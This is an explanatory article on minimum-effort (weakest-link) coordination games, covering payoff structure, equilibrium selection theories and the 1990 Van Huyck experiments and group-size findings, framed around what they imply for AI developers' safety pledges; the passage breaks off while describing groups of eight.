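# Minimum-Effort Coordination Experiments and What They Predict for AI Safety Pledges

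## How the minimum-effort game works

A minimum-effort game is a model of group work in which each player chooses how much effort to make, pays for their own effort, and receives a reward that depends on the lowest effort in the group. Economists also call it the weakest-link game, and use it to study why everyone in a group might end up careless even though all would gain if all were careful. The same outcome is best for every player. Yet *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports that when groups of 14 to 16 students played the game for money, they fell to the lowest effort.

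The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the problem in 1983 with an imaginary island called Anarchia, which has no government. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) summarise the example. Each citizen owns a wedge-shaped slice of the island and builds a dike along its coast. The land is flat, so water that gets over one dike floods everybody. The lowest dike therefore sets the flood protection for all, and an islander who builds higher than the lowest neighbour gains no protection from the extra height. Riedl and colleagues also mention more ordinary cases, such as an aircraft that cannot leave until the slowest ground crew has finished, and a jointly written paper that is about as good as the work of its least careful co-author.

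People who study AI safety care about the game because a safety pledge, a public commitment by an AI developer to take stated precautions, may protect the public very little if a rival takes none. Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability), warned in its February 2026 safety policy that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

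### The payoffs

Van Huyck and colleagues, who had mainly recessions in mind, gave the game the form that most later experiments use. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, traces their version to models of an economy stuck with too little demand, and further back to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters catch the stag only if none of them leaves to chase rabbits.

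Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort. All choose at the same time and without talking. The lowest number in the group is the group minimum, and each player then earns

payoff = a × (group minimum) − b × (own effort) + c

Here a is what each player gains when the group minimum rises by one step, and b is what it costs a player to raise their own effort by one step. The constant c only keeps payoffs from going negative. The game requires a to be greater than b. If b were greater, players would lose by raising their effort even if everyone else did the same, so low effort would be the best choice.

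In the main version of the experiment a was $0.20, b was $0.10 and c was $0.60. The benefit-cost ratio, a divided by b, was therefore 2. The students saw the formula as a table of payoffs. Here it is in dollars, with the lowest effort first:

| Own effort | Minimum 1 | Minimum 2 | Minimum 3 | Minimum 4 | Minimum 5 | Minimum 6 | Minimum 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
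| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | – | – |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | – |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

The dashes mark combinations that cannot happen, because a player's own effort counts towards the minimum. A player gains 20 cents each time the minimum rises a step (moving right along a row) and loses 10 cents for each step of effort above the minimum (moving down a column).

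The formula does not include the number of players, so a pair and a group of fifteen face the same table. The only difference is how many other people each player has to rely on. The constant c does not affect the incentives. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber subtracted 40 cents from every entry, so a student who chose 7 could lose 30 cents in a round. The differences between entries did not change, and Weber notes that experiments with the two tables produce similar contrasts between small and large groups.

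### One round, worked through

Suppose fifteen students play. Fourteen choose 7 and one chooses 3, so the group minimum is 3.

Each of the fourteen students who chose 7 earns 0.20 × 3 − 0.10 × 7 + 0.60, or 50 cents. The student who chose 3 earns 0.20 × 3 − 0.10 × 3 + 0.60, or 90 cents. That is 40 cents more than each of the others earns, but less than the student would have earned by choosing 7, which would have raised the minimum to 7 and paid everyone $1.30. Choosing 3 therefore cost the student 40 cents and each of the others 80 cents.

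The fourteen students who chose 7 would also have done better with a different choice. Because one student chose 3, each of them earned 50 cents, and any one of them could have earned 90 by choosing 3 as well. If everyone acted on hindsight in the next round, the fourteen would drop to 3 and the one would rise to 7. The minimum would still be 3, and the student who chose 7 would earn 50 cents. If everyone did the same again, that student would return to 3, and all fifteen would be at 3.

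Nothing in this story needs a player who prefers the low outcome. It needs one player who hesitated once.

### Seven equilibria, from worst to best

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Every outcome in which all players choose the same effort is an equilibrium. If everyone chooses 4, for example, each player earns $1.00. A player who moves alone to 5 pays another ten cents for effort while the minimum stays at 4, and so earns 90 cents. A player who moves alone to 3 saves ten cents on effort but loses 20 cents because the minimum falls to 3, and so also earns 90 cents. The same arithmetic applies at every other level, except that players can only move up from 1 and down from 7.

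Outcomes with unequal efforts fail this test because anyone above the group minimum is paying for extra effort that earns nothing and would gain by reducing it. A player's best reply is to match the lowest choice among the others, a rule that also appears in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025). So the game has seven equilibria in which players pick a definite number. It also has equilibria in which players choose at random between numbers, but experimenters usually ignore those.

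Each of the seven equilibria pays everyone more than the one below it, so all players rank them in the same order. When the whole group moves up a step, each player gains 20 cents from the higher minimum and pays 10 cents for the extra effort, a net gain of 10 cents. Everyone earns 70 cents if all choose 1, 80 cents if all choose 2, and so on up to $1.30 if all choose 7. The equilibrium where all choose 7 is the efficient one because everyone earns the most there.

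Raising the group's minimum effort takes more people than lowering it. If fifteen players are all choosing 4, the minimum rises to 5 only if all of them move up together, but it falls to 3 if any one of them chooses 3.

### Mismatch and coordination failure

Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, point out that economists have used "coordination failure" in two senses. In the first, the players' choices do not match, so the group is not at an equilibrium. In the second, the choices match, but at an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another available one. Van Huyck and colleagues used the second sense, which was then becoming the convention in macroeconomics.

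In the worked round above, the choices do not match, and the fifteen students earn $7.90 between them. They would have earned $19.50 if all of them had chosen 7, and $10.50 if all had chosen 1, which is a coordination failure. The mismatch earns them the least, but it is unstable because at least one student could earn more by changing their choice. The coordination failure loses them less money but can last indefinitely, since no student can earn more by changing alone. A group may well end up there because its members are trying to stop losing money to mismatches.

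### Why a sensible player might choose 1

A player who chooses 1 earns 70 cents whatever the others do, while one who chooses 7 can earn as much as $1.30 or as little as 10 cents. The lowest effort is the secure choice, the one with the best worst-case payoff, and each extra step of effort lowers that payoff by 10 cents.

The players had no reason to be unsure of the rules or payoffs, but they could not know what the others would do. This is called strategic uncertainty. According to Crawford, choosing 7 makes sense only for a player who thinks the case for 7 is so obvious that all the others will probably find it obvious too, and will expect everyone else to find it so. That is not much to expect of one partner, but it may be a lot to expect of fourteen, even if they all understand the payoff table and would like to earn $1.30. Weber remarks that uncertainty about the others can be enough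 to make a player choose a number below 7. A player may therefore choose a low number because they worry that someone else is worried, not because they are lazy or confused.

Playing again might settle the doubt, because players can come to treat an earlier outcome as a precedent and expect it to be repeated, but a bad outcome can become a precedent as easily as a good one. Talking might also settle it. Economists call free, non-binding messages cheap talk, and it is not obvious in advance whether "I will choose 7" should reassure anybody. Van Huyck and colleagues allowed no messages, and in most of their sessions they announced only the group minimum after each round.

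### How it differs from the prisoner's dilemma

The minimum-effort game differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces a two-player textbook version of the minimum-effort game, in which contributing costs 1 and each player receives 2 only if both contribute. The table below compares a player's payoffs in that game with those in a standard prisoner's dilemma.

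| What happens | Weakest-link game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 1 | 2 |
| You contribute, the other does not | −1 | 0 |
| You do not, the other does | 0 | 3 |
| Neither contributes | 0 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner contributes gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by contributing, so even a player who fully trusts the partner has no reason to contribute. In the weakest-link game, the same player gets 1 by contributing and 0 by holding back, so trusting the partner to contribute is reason enough to contribute too.

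The same contrast holds between the minimum-effort game and the usual kind of public good, where contributions add up. Suppose a, b and c stayed the same for the fifteen students, but a multiplied the group's average effort instead of its minimum. If all chose 7, they would still earn $1.30 each. But one step of effort would cost a student ten cents and return little more than one cent, because it would move the average by only a fifteenth of a step. A student who chose 3 while the rest chose 7 would earn about $1.65, and the rest would still get about $1.25. That student would be free-riding on the others' effort, and would earn even more by choosing 1. Under the minimum rule, a student who chooses less than the rest gains nothing from their extra effort. In Brooks's version of the standard argument, an islander who leaves the dike-building to a neighbour gets no protection from the neighbour's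 dike.

For this reason economists at first thought of the weakest-link rule as the hopeful case. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free-riding under this rule and the most where only the highest contribution counts, and their results matched. The textbook that Brooks quotes calls it "sensible" for both players to contribute. This reasoning is right about free-riding, but it leaves out the fear that somebody else will hold back, which the 1990 experiments revealed in large groups. In a minimum-effort game, a player who has promised to cooperate and expects the others to keep their promises does best by cooperating too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma that player would gain by breaking the promise.

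The laboratory game is simpler than a real island because all its players have the same costs and benefits. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to a diagram in his earlier paper, drew two people who want different amounts of protection. Any matching level can be an equilibrium, up to the most that the less keen person wants, and he took the highest of these as the outcome. Above that level, one person can gain only at the other's expense, so more care benefits everyone only up to a point. By choosing the highest level, Hirshleifer also assumed that the two people would solve the coordination problem that the experiments later measured.

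Brooks has a more basic complaint: nothing stops an islander from building a dike around their own land. If two owners split a square island in half, each already has to defend a length of coast equal to two sides of the square. A dike along the inland boundary adds one more side, so an owner can stay dry whatever the neighbour does by building half as much again. Brooks concludes that Anarchia is a poor example of the thing it made famous. The formula survives the objection, but it applies only when a careful player can't protect themselves separately.

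## What theory predicts about where groups settle

Knowing the seven equilibria is not enough to predict which one a group will reach. Fifteen students who all choose 1 are at a Nash equilibrium, and so are fifteen who all choose 7. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, point out that the equilibria also stay the same when the group grows or effort gets cheaper. All seven remain because b is below a in each case, even though most people would expect more effort from a pair than from a crowd, and more when a step costs 1 cent than when it costs 19.

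Game theorists often narrow a list of equilibria with "refinements", which rule out any equilibrium that would not survive occasional small mistakes by players. Refinements rule out none of the seven equilibria here, because a player who moves alone from any of them loses money, even if there is a tiny chance that somebody else will slip. Repeating the game doesn't narrow the list either. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, notes that any fixed pattern of jumps, such as everyone choosing 7 in odd rounds and 2 in even ones, is an equilibrium of the repeated game. To predict where a group will settle, a theorist has to add either a principle for choosing among equilibria or an account of how players reach one.

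### The best outcome and the safest choice

Under the simplest principle, payoff dominance, players choose the equilibrium that pays everybody more than any other, if there is one. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave this principle priority in their 1988 general theory of equilibrium selection. Their theory therefore predicts that everyone will choose 7, whatever the size of the group.

Under the opposite principle, security, each player makes the secure choice and everyone ends up at 1, again at any group size and any cost. A player who followed it would choose 1 even if the other fourteen had chosen 7 in each of the last hundred rounds.

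Neither principle allows for degrees of doubt. Under payoff dominance, players have no doubts about each other, and under security, they act as if the worst were certain. Crawford compared payoff dominance with students' first choices in the 1990 experiments and found that it correctly predicted 31% of them in the large groups and 37% in pairs that changed every round. Random guessing would have been right 14% of the time, but if players had no doubts about each other, nearly all of them should have made the predicted choice.

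### How sure a player has to be

Suppose a player is deciding between 1 and 7, and thinks that the others will either all choose 7 or leave the group minimum at 1. Call the chance that they all choose 7 q. If they do, choosing 7 instead of 1 raises the minimum by six steps and costs six steps of effort, a gain of 6(a − b). If they don't, the extra effort earns nothing and costs 6b. Choosing 7 is at least as good on average when

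q × 6(a − b) ≥ (1 − q) × 6b

which simplifies to q ≥ b/a. This belief threshold is one divided by the benefit-cost ratio. In the 1990 experiment a player stood to gain 60 cents or lose 60 cents, and so needed at least an even chance.

An even chance sounds modest, but it has to cover everyone else at once. If each of the other n − 1 players chooses 7 independently with probability p, the condition becomes

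p^(n − 1) ≥ b/a

The table gives the lowest p that satisfies it. The middle column has the 1990 payoffs.

| Players | b/a = 0.25 | b/a = 0.5 | b/a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.630 | 0.794 | 0.909 |
| 8 | 0.820 | 0.906 | 0.960 |
| 16 | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.981 |

In a group of sixteen with the 1990 payoffs, a player should choose the lowest effort, 1, if they think each of the others has more than about a 4.5% chance of choosing low effort. Halving the cost of effort raises this threshold to 8.8%. In a pair, the threshold is 50% even at the original cost.

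The effect of group size depends on the others choosing independently. If they have all heard the same announcement, and will either all believe it or all ignore it, then q equals p and group size no longer matters. Crawford observes that without such a link between their choices, the belief that large groups fail is self-confirming, because anyone who holds it has good reason to choose low.

Players can also choose 2 to 6, and similar reasoning applies. Each extra step of effort costs b, and it adds a to the player's payoff only if everyone else chooses at least that number. So the best choice is the highest number that the player thinks everyone else will reach with probability at least b/a.

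The students' first choices show how demanding this is. According to the figures in Crawford's 1991 paper, 105 of the 107 students in the large groups began with 2 or more, and 100 began with 3 or more. If a student faced fourteen others picked at random from that pool, the chance that all of them chose at least 2 would be about 77%, and the chance that all chose at least 3 would be about 39%. With a threshold of 50%, the most profitable choice in that round was 2, even though only five students chose it and nearly all the rest chose higher.

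### Risk dominance and the potential function

Harsanyi and Selten also proposed risk dominance, which takes into account players' doubt about what others will do. Roughly, it selects the equilibrium that remains a best reply over the wider range of beliefs. With two players and two neighbouring effort levels, a player who moves alone from the higher level loses a − b, and one who moves alone from the lower level loses b. The low equilibrium is risk dominant if b is the larger loss, which happens when the benefit-cost ratio, a/b, is below 2. In the 1990 payoffs the ratio is exactly 2, so neither equilibrium is risk dominant for pairs.

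Goeree and Holt say there is no agreed way to extend risk dominance to larger groups. Harsanyi and Selten used a "tracing procedure", in which players start from a naive guess about the others, work out everyone's best replies and revise the guess until they all agree. Crawford calculates that this procedure predicts an effort of 1 in the large groups and 4 in the changing pairs. Those predictions match only 2% and 17% of first choices, which is worse than payoff dominance, but in the large groups the procedure is much better than payoff dominance at predicting where the students ended up.

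Goeree and Holt turn instead to the potential function. This is a single formula for the whole group, and whenever one player alone changes effort, it rises or falls by the same amount as that player's payoff. For the minimum-effort game it is

V = a × (group minimum) − b × (sum of all efforts)

If all fifteen students are at 4 and one drops to 3, that student's payoff falls by 10 cents, and so does V.

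When everyone chooses the same effort e, the potential V equals (a − nb) × e. It is highest at an effort of 7 if the benefit-cost ratio a/b exceeds the number of players n, and at 1 if the ratio is less than n. For a pair, this is the same test as risk dominance. With fifteen players in the 1990 game, a was 20 cents and nb was $1.50, so the potential was highest at 1. Goeree and Holt remark that the 1990 design was rather extreme, with large groups at about seven times the critical value and pairs exactly at it.

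V includes everyone's costs but only one player's benefit, so it can fall while every player's earnings rise, and it does not measure how well off the group is. The belief threshold gives one reason to expect players to maximise it anyway. A player with no idea how reliable the others are might treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average of p^(n − 1) is then 1/n, so this player believes there is a 1/n chance that all the others will choose 7. Choosing 7 has the higher expected payoff if 1/n is greater than b/a, which is the same condition as a > nb.

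### Noise and the logit equilibrium

The potential function gives an all-or-nothing answer: everyone at 7 or everyone at 1. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, allows for messier behaviour. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe the player in this theory as a "better responder" who picks well-paying actions more often than badly paying ones, but not every time. In the usual version, the logit equilibrium, the chance of choosing an effort is proportional to

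exp(expected payoff from that effort ÷ μ)

where μ measures the noise. If μ is very large, players choose almost at random. If it is close to zero, they almost always make the best choice. It is an equilibrium because the expected payoffs already allow for everyone else's noise.

Noise in players' choices makes the cost of effort and group size matter. If the others never slip, a player matches their minimum, and the cost of effort is irrelevant as long as b is below a. If they may slip, a player has to weigh the risk of aiming too high, which wastes b for each step, against that of aiming too low, which forgoes a − b for each step. When b is small, aiming too high loses less, so players do it more often, which makes high effort safer for everyone else. Each additional player is another person who might slip, so high effort is riskier in larger groups.

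A small example shows the size of these effects. Players can choose only 1 or 7, a is 20 cents, and μ is 30 cents. In the logit equilibrium, each player in a pair chooses 7 about 94% of the time when effort costs 5 cents a step, and 6% of the time when it costs 15 cents. In a group of fifteen with effort at 5 cents a step, each player chooses 7 27% of the time. Everyone choosing 7 is a Nash equilibrium in all three cases.

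Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, worked out the theory for efforts that can take any value in a range. In the notation used here, their equilibrium condition for n players is

μ × f′(e) = f(e) × [a × (1 − F(e))^(n − 1) − b]

Here f(e) describes how common effort e is, f′(e) is its slope, and F(e) is the share of choices below e. The bracket is the belief threshold again. As e rises, f(e) increases while the chance that everyone else chooses more than e is above b/a, and decreases after that. There is only one such equilibrium for each amount of noise, so the theory makes a single prediction instead of allowing many Nash equilibria. Predicted effort falls when cost or group size rises.

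This equilibrium also maximises "stochastic potential", the expected value of V plus μ times a measure of how spread out the choices are. As the noise fades, the spread term vanishes and the theory predicts whichever outcome maximises V. Players do not need to know any of this. *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2004) describes people who only nudge their choices towards higher payoffs, with random errors, and shows that this process is stable in every game that has a potential function.

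The logit equilibrium depends only on payoffs, but other things may also influence what players choose. Kovach and Tserenjigmid argue that some actions attract players for other reasons, for instance because they are easy to notice or leave little to regret. They add a bonus to the expected payoff of these "focal" actions. In the minimum-effort game, 7 is an obvious candidate because everyone would like the whole group to choose it, but 1 is also a candidate. The size of any bonus has to be estimated from data.

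### Crawford's adaptive model

Crawford's model describes how a group's choices change from round to round, while the theories so far describe only where the group ends up. In his view, those changes determine where the group settles.

In the first round the students have different hunches about each other, so their choices are scattered around some average. They then see the group minimum and adjust:

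new effort = β × (last minimum) + (1 − β) × (own last effort) + shock

β measures how far players move from their last choice towards the last minimum, as a fraction of the gap. Crawford estimated it at 0.25 for the large groups, so a student who chose 6 when the minimum was 3 would drop to 5.25, before adding the shock and rounding to a whole number. The shock is a random amount that differs between players because they interpret the same result differently.

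Without shocks after the first round, everyone above the minimum would come down towards it and nobody would go below it, so the group would settle at its first minimum. Shocks occasionally push someone below it. Crawford calculates that if fourteen players are above the minimum and each has a 1% chance of dropping below it in the next round, the minimum falls 13% of the time. At 5% each it falls 51% of the time, and at 10% each, 77%. In the first series of large-group rounds it fell on 9 of the 13 occasions when it could. For the minimum to rise, everyone at the bottom has to move up while nobody else comes down to replace them, which almost never happens in a large group. Small disagreements that would cancel out in an average therefore pull the minimum down.

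In the last step, the shocks shrink as players who have watched the same results for several rounds start to read them in the same way. The group then stays at whatever effort level it has reached. Crawford proves that if the shocks die away fast enough, all choices are certain to converge on one effort level. That level depends on how quickly players learn to predict each other compared with how quickly their effort falls. He compares this to a faculty meeting that cannot start until everyone is there. Members who dislike waiting arrive a little later each time, and they are all late by the time they can predict each other perfectly.

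For the average final effort Crawford gives an approximation:

final effort ≈ α + m × β × S

Here α is the average first choice, 5.45 for the large groups. S is the spread of players' beliefs, summed over all rounds, and he thought it very unlikely to be below 10. The number m is the average position of the lowest of n random draws, in standard deviations from the mean, and is −1.74 for fifteen players. With S at 10, the result is 5.45 − 1.74 × 0.25 × 10, or 1.10, and a larger S would lower it further. For four players m is only −1.03, which with the other numbers unchanged would give about 2.9, though a smaller group would probably start and learn differently.

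When pairs change every round, a player with the 1990 payoffs does best to match the typical member of the whole population, because the threshold is one half. High and low shocks then cancel out, so m is zero and the model predicts no decline from the starting average of 4.30. Weber later extended the model to groups that start small and grow.

### Rare mistakes over a very long time

Stochastic stability analysis makes similar assumptions, except that the noise never stops. Players usually make their best reply to what the others are doing, but with some small, constant probability they do something else. The analysis finds where the group spends most of its time as that probability approaches zero.

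Theory predicts where a group settles by counting the mistakes needed to move it from one equilibrium to another. If fifteen players are all at 7, one player who slips to 1 makes 1 the best reply for everyone else. If they are all at 1, at least fourteen have to slip upwards together before the remaining player wants to choose 7. If each slip has a chance of one in a thousand, the fall requires a one-in-a-thousand event, and the climb requires one with a probability of about 1 in 10^42. So in the long run the group is almost always at 1. Crawford shows that the prediction is the same for any large group, so it explains why pairs and large groups differ but not why a group of five might differ from one of fifty. He also cites James Bergin and Barton Lipman's result that any of the equilibria can become the long-run outcome if mistakes are more likely in some situations than in others.

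*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) models randomly matched pairs of players who give extra weight to either bad or good outcomes. Sufficiently risk-averse populations settle at the secure equilibrium, and sufficiently risk-seeking ones at the efficient equilibrium. For a choice between 1 and 7 with the 1990 payoffs in dollars, the model's belief threshold is 1/(1 + exp(0.6β)), where β is now the attitude to risk. The threshold is 0.50 for a risk-neutral player, 0.65 for a risk-averse player with β = −1, and 0.35 for a risk-seeking player with β = 1.

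People with different attitudes to risk may not settle on the same action. In *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026), a population can stay split permanently, with cautious members choosing one action and bold members the other, even though everyone would gain from agreeing on the better one. This happens only if the two groups' attitudes are far enough apart and both groups are large.

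Other models change what players see or whom they meet. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, assume that newcomers look at the minimums of a few past rounds and choose the best reply to those. Suppose that effort costs half of what it can earn, and that one newcomer in ten looks at only one round while the rest look at many. In groups of fifteen, one person who chooses low effort lowers the minimum for everyone, and enough newcomers see that result and choose low effort themselves for it to spread. In groups of four, fewer people see it, and high effort survives. Once everyone has adopted low effort, it is stable at any group size. Li, Cong and Wang (2018), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of minimum-effort coordination games*, find that when people play in pairs, high effort wins if it costs less than half of what it can earn. It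 can also win at higher costs if the population splits into many separate sets and successful sets attract members.

### Where the theories disagree

With the 1990 payoffs, most of these theories predict low effort in a group of fifteen. Their predictions differ more about pairs and about what might lead a large group to higher effort.

| Theory | Changing pairs | Group of fifteen | Would cheaper effort help the fifteen? |
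|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | 7 | 7 | No need |
| Security | 1 | 1 | No |
| Potential function | Tie | 1 | Yes, once the benefit-cost ratio passes 15 |
| Logit equilibrium | Spread around the middle | Mostly low | Yes, gradually |
| Stochastic stability | Any level | 1 | No |
| Crawford's model | Near the starting average | About 1 | Only through first choices and learning |

Cutting the cost of effort would therefore be a good way to test the two theories against each other. If the benefit-cost ratio were 20, the efforts that maximise the potential would rise to 7, but stochastic stability would still predict that fifteen players settle at 1, because one player's mistake would still be enough to lower the group's effort.

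The theories also disagree about whether a group's history affects where it settles. Suppose a temporary reward gets fifteen people to choose 7 for long enough that they come to trust each other, and then the reward stops. In Crawford's model they may well stay at 7, because the shocks that would have pulled them down have died away. Logit equilibrium and stochastic stability predict that they will eventually slide back, whatever their history. Crawford thinks the noise persists only if something new keeps unsettling the players, or if people keep joining and leaving. He admits that no finite amount of data can refute a long-run prediction. But such a prediction is not much use to a group that plays ten rounds if it takes a million rounds to come true.

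Crawford's model fits the 1990 results better than its rivals, partly because he estimated its parameters from those results. He thinks this is unavoidable, and cites Thomas Schelling, who likened a purely theoretical treatment of coordination to proving by logic alone that people will laugh at a joke. The model therefore cannot predict how high a new group's effort will start or how quickly its members will learn to anticipate each other's choices.

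## Experiments with fixed groups and no communication

In 1990, Van Huyck and colleagues ran seven sessions of their experiment, each with 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University. The students learned the rules together, so each knew that the others had the same payoff table. They could not talk before or during play. Crawford reports that a student could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session, so careless choices cost them money.

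The experimenters usually announced only the group minimum, so a student who had chosen 7 and heard that the minimum was 3 knew that at least one person had chosen 3, but not who or how many. In a few cases the experimenters announced everyone's choices, which seems to have made little difference.

Each group began with ten rounds at the payoffs described earlier, where each step of effort cost 10 cents. Some groups stopped there, while others played with free effort and then with costly effort again. Some of the students who continued then played in pairs. The experimenters described each stage only just before it began, so nobody could plan for the later ones.

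### The fall to the lowest effort

About a third of the 107 students chose 7 in the first round, and only two chose 1. But Weber notes that after the third round the minimum was 1 in all seven sessions.

The two students who chose 1 in the first round were in at most two of the seven sessions, so in at least five sessions nobody began at 1. The minimum still fell to 1 in those sessions by the fourth round, which can only happen if somebody chooses a number below the minimum they have just heard.

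A student can have good reason to choose a number below the last minimum. Suppose the first announced minimum is 3. With these payoffs, choosing 3 is better than choosing 2 only if there is at least an even chance that all the other students will choose 3 or more. A student who had expected a minimum of 5 has learned that somebody is more cautious than they thought, and may well doubt that fourteen people will all choose 3 or more. If one student chooses 2 for this reason, the next announced minimum is 2, and everyone has new reason for doubt.

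Most students lowered their choices more slowly than the minimum fell. By the tenth round, 72% had reached 1, and it was the most common choice in every session. The rest were still paying for effort that earned them nothing. Ten rounds with everyone at 7 would have paid each student $13.00, compared with $7.00 if everyone had chosen 1.

Crawford cites similar results that Isaac and colleagues got in 1989 with a game like this one, and says that informal demonstrations with simplified versions easily reproduce the pattern.

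### When effort was free

The second stage of the experiment is evidence against the possibility that the students misunderstood the payoff table. The experimenters cut the cost of effort to zero and changed nothing else, so each student earned 60 cents plus 20 cents times the group minimum, whatever they chose themselves. Choosing 7 could not reduce a student's earnings and might increase them.

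In the first round with free effort, 84% of the students chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. Over the previous ten rounds, in the same groups, these students' choices had fallen towards 1. Crawford concludes that they had understood their incentives all along, and that their choices had fallen because they doubted one another. When effort is free, that doubt doesn't affect the best choice, because the belief threshold, b/a, is zero.

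Even if each of fifteen students independently chose 7 with a probability of 96%, the group's minimum would be 7 only about 54% of the time. With a probability of 84%, that falls to about 7% of the time.

The experimenters then restored the cost of 10 cents a step. Although almost everyone had just been choosing 7, 84% of the students had dropped to 1 within five rounds, a larger share than had done so in ten rounds the first time.

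This comes close to the case on which the theories disagree, where a temporary inducement gets a large group to choose 7 and then stops. The group's choices fell again, as the logit equilibrium and stochastic stability predict. But this is a weak test of whether trust can last. Someone who chooses 7 when it costs nothing gives no sign that they would do so at a cost, so the students had learned little about each other that was relevant to the next stage. They had also seen the same group fail at the same payoffs, and may have taken that as the precedent. A better test would have started with the free rounds, before anyone had seen the group fail.

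### Fixed pairs and changing pairs

Some of the students then played in pairs, with one group of three, using the original payoff table. They had already been through two collapses in the large group. If that experience had simply made them pessimistic about the game, their choices should have stayed near 1.

When students kept the same partner, 12 of the 14 pairs reached the efficient equilibrium, according to Weber, who also reports that Camerer and Knez later replicated the result. Crawford counts students instead of pairs and finds that 90% of them had chosen effort level 7 within seven rounds.

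Students who changed partners every round did much worse than those in fixed pairs. Their choices showed no clear trend, and Yi (1999), in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games*, gives their median effort as 5. Yi also points out that the logit equilibrium does not distinguish between the two kinds of pair, because it treats every round as a separate game. It predicts an effort of about 4 for both, which is close for changing pairs but far off for fixed ones.

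With a fixed partner, a student can gain by continuing to choose a high number after the partner chooses a lower one. Suppose one student chooses 7 and the other 4, and both hear that the minimum was 4. The student at 7 earns 70 cents and could have had $1.00 by choosing 4, so holding out for another round costs 30 cents. If the partner then comes up to 7, both earn $1.30 a round, which is 30 cents more than they would get by settling at 4, so one round at 7 together makes up for one round of waiting.

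The student who chose 4 cannot see how high the other student's choice is, but can find out cheaply. Choosing 5 immediately raises the minimum and earns the student an extra 10 cents, which is a good reason to try 6 next.

When partners change, the student who waits pays the cost and a stranger gets the benefit. In a group of fifteen, a student who moves up from 4 to 5 while anyone else stays at 4 loses 10 cents and learns only that somebody is still at 4. Crawford observes that, outside the fixed pairs, students seemed to use past results to predict the others' choices rather than to influence them. This observation fits this account, although the experiment was not designed to test it.

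### How outcomes change with group size

Weber pooled the results of several experiments in which players chose whole numbers from 1 to 7 and would all have earned the most if everyone had chosen 7. The table shows the group minimum in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 | Minimum of 2 to 6 | Minimum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
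| 6 | 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The biggest change occurs between groups of two and groups of three. In the fifth round, only five of the 27 groups of three had a minimum of 7, ten had a minimum of 1, and the rest were in between. Of the 24 groups of six or more, only two, both with six members, had a minimum above 1, and neither was at 7. According to Weber, groups whose minimum had reached 1 did not raise it afterwards.

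The belief threshold is one possible reason for the early break. With the 1990 payoffs, a player choosing between 7 and 1 must believe that each other player is at least 50% likely to choose 7 in a pair, and at least 71% likely in a group of three, to prefer 7. Adding a third player raises this threshold more than adding any later player does.

The table calls for some caution because different researchers ran the different group sizes with different students. It also includes only two groups of nine and none of four or five. Di Girolamo (2015) avoids part of this problem by comparing groups of three and six within one ten-round experiment, and again finds that the smaller groups coordinate more easily. Weber also ran five groups of twelve, with students from Stanford, Caltech and Carnegie Mellon. The instructions described the game as a group report to which each member contributed a section,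 so it should have felt like ordinary teamwork. None of the five groups coordinated above 1 in twelve rounds.

Group size matters partly because a larger group is more likely to include someone cautious. But small groups also improve with practice, so this can't be the whole explanation. Of the students in changing pairs, 37% chose 7 at first. If the fixed pairs began the same way, both members would have chosen 7 in about 14% of them in the first round, yet in 86% of them both members eventually did. Fixed pairs raised their effort from a starting point similar to that of large groups, whose effort fell.

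Whether a large group's choices fall also depends on the payment rule. In a companion experiment published in 1991, the same three researchers paid groups of nine according to the group's median choice. The median is the middle choice, so one cautious player can't move it when the other eight agree. Players lost money for being too far from the median in either direction, and all of them preferred a high median to a low one. Crawford reports that, with few exceptions, each group settled completely at its starting median within five or ten rounds. That median was usually below 7, so these groups too earned less than they could have.

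### Groups of eight and of twenty-four

All five groups of eight in Weber's table were at 1 by the fifth round. Riedl and colleagues later ran eight more groups of that size at Maastricht University, as the comparison condition for a study of partner choice. The groups played 30 rounds with the 1990 payoff table in points, each worth half a euro cent. Every student could see the full history of each member's choices, with members identified only by letter.

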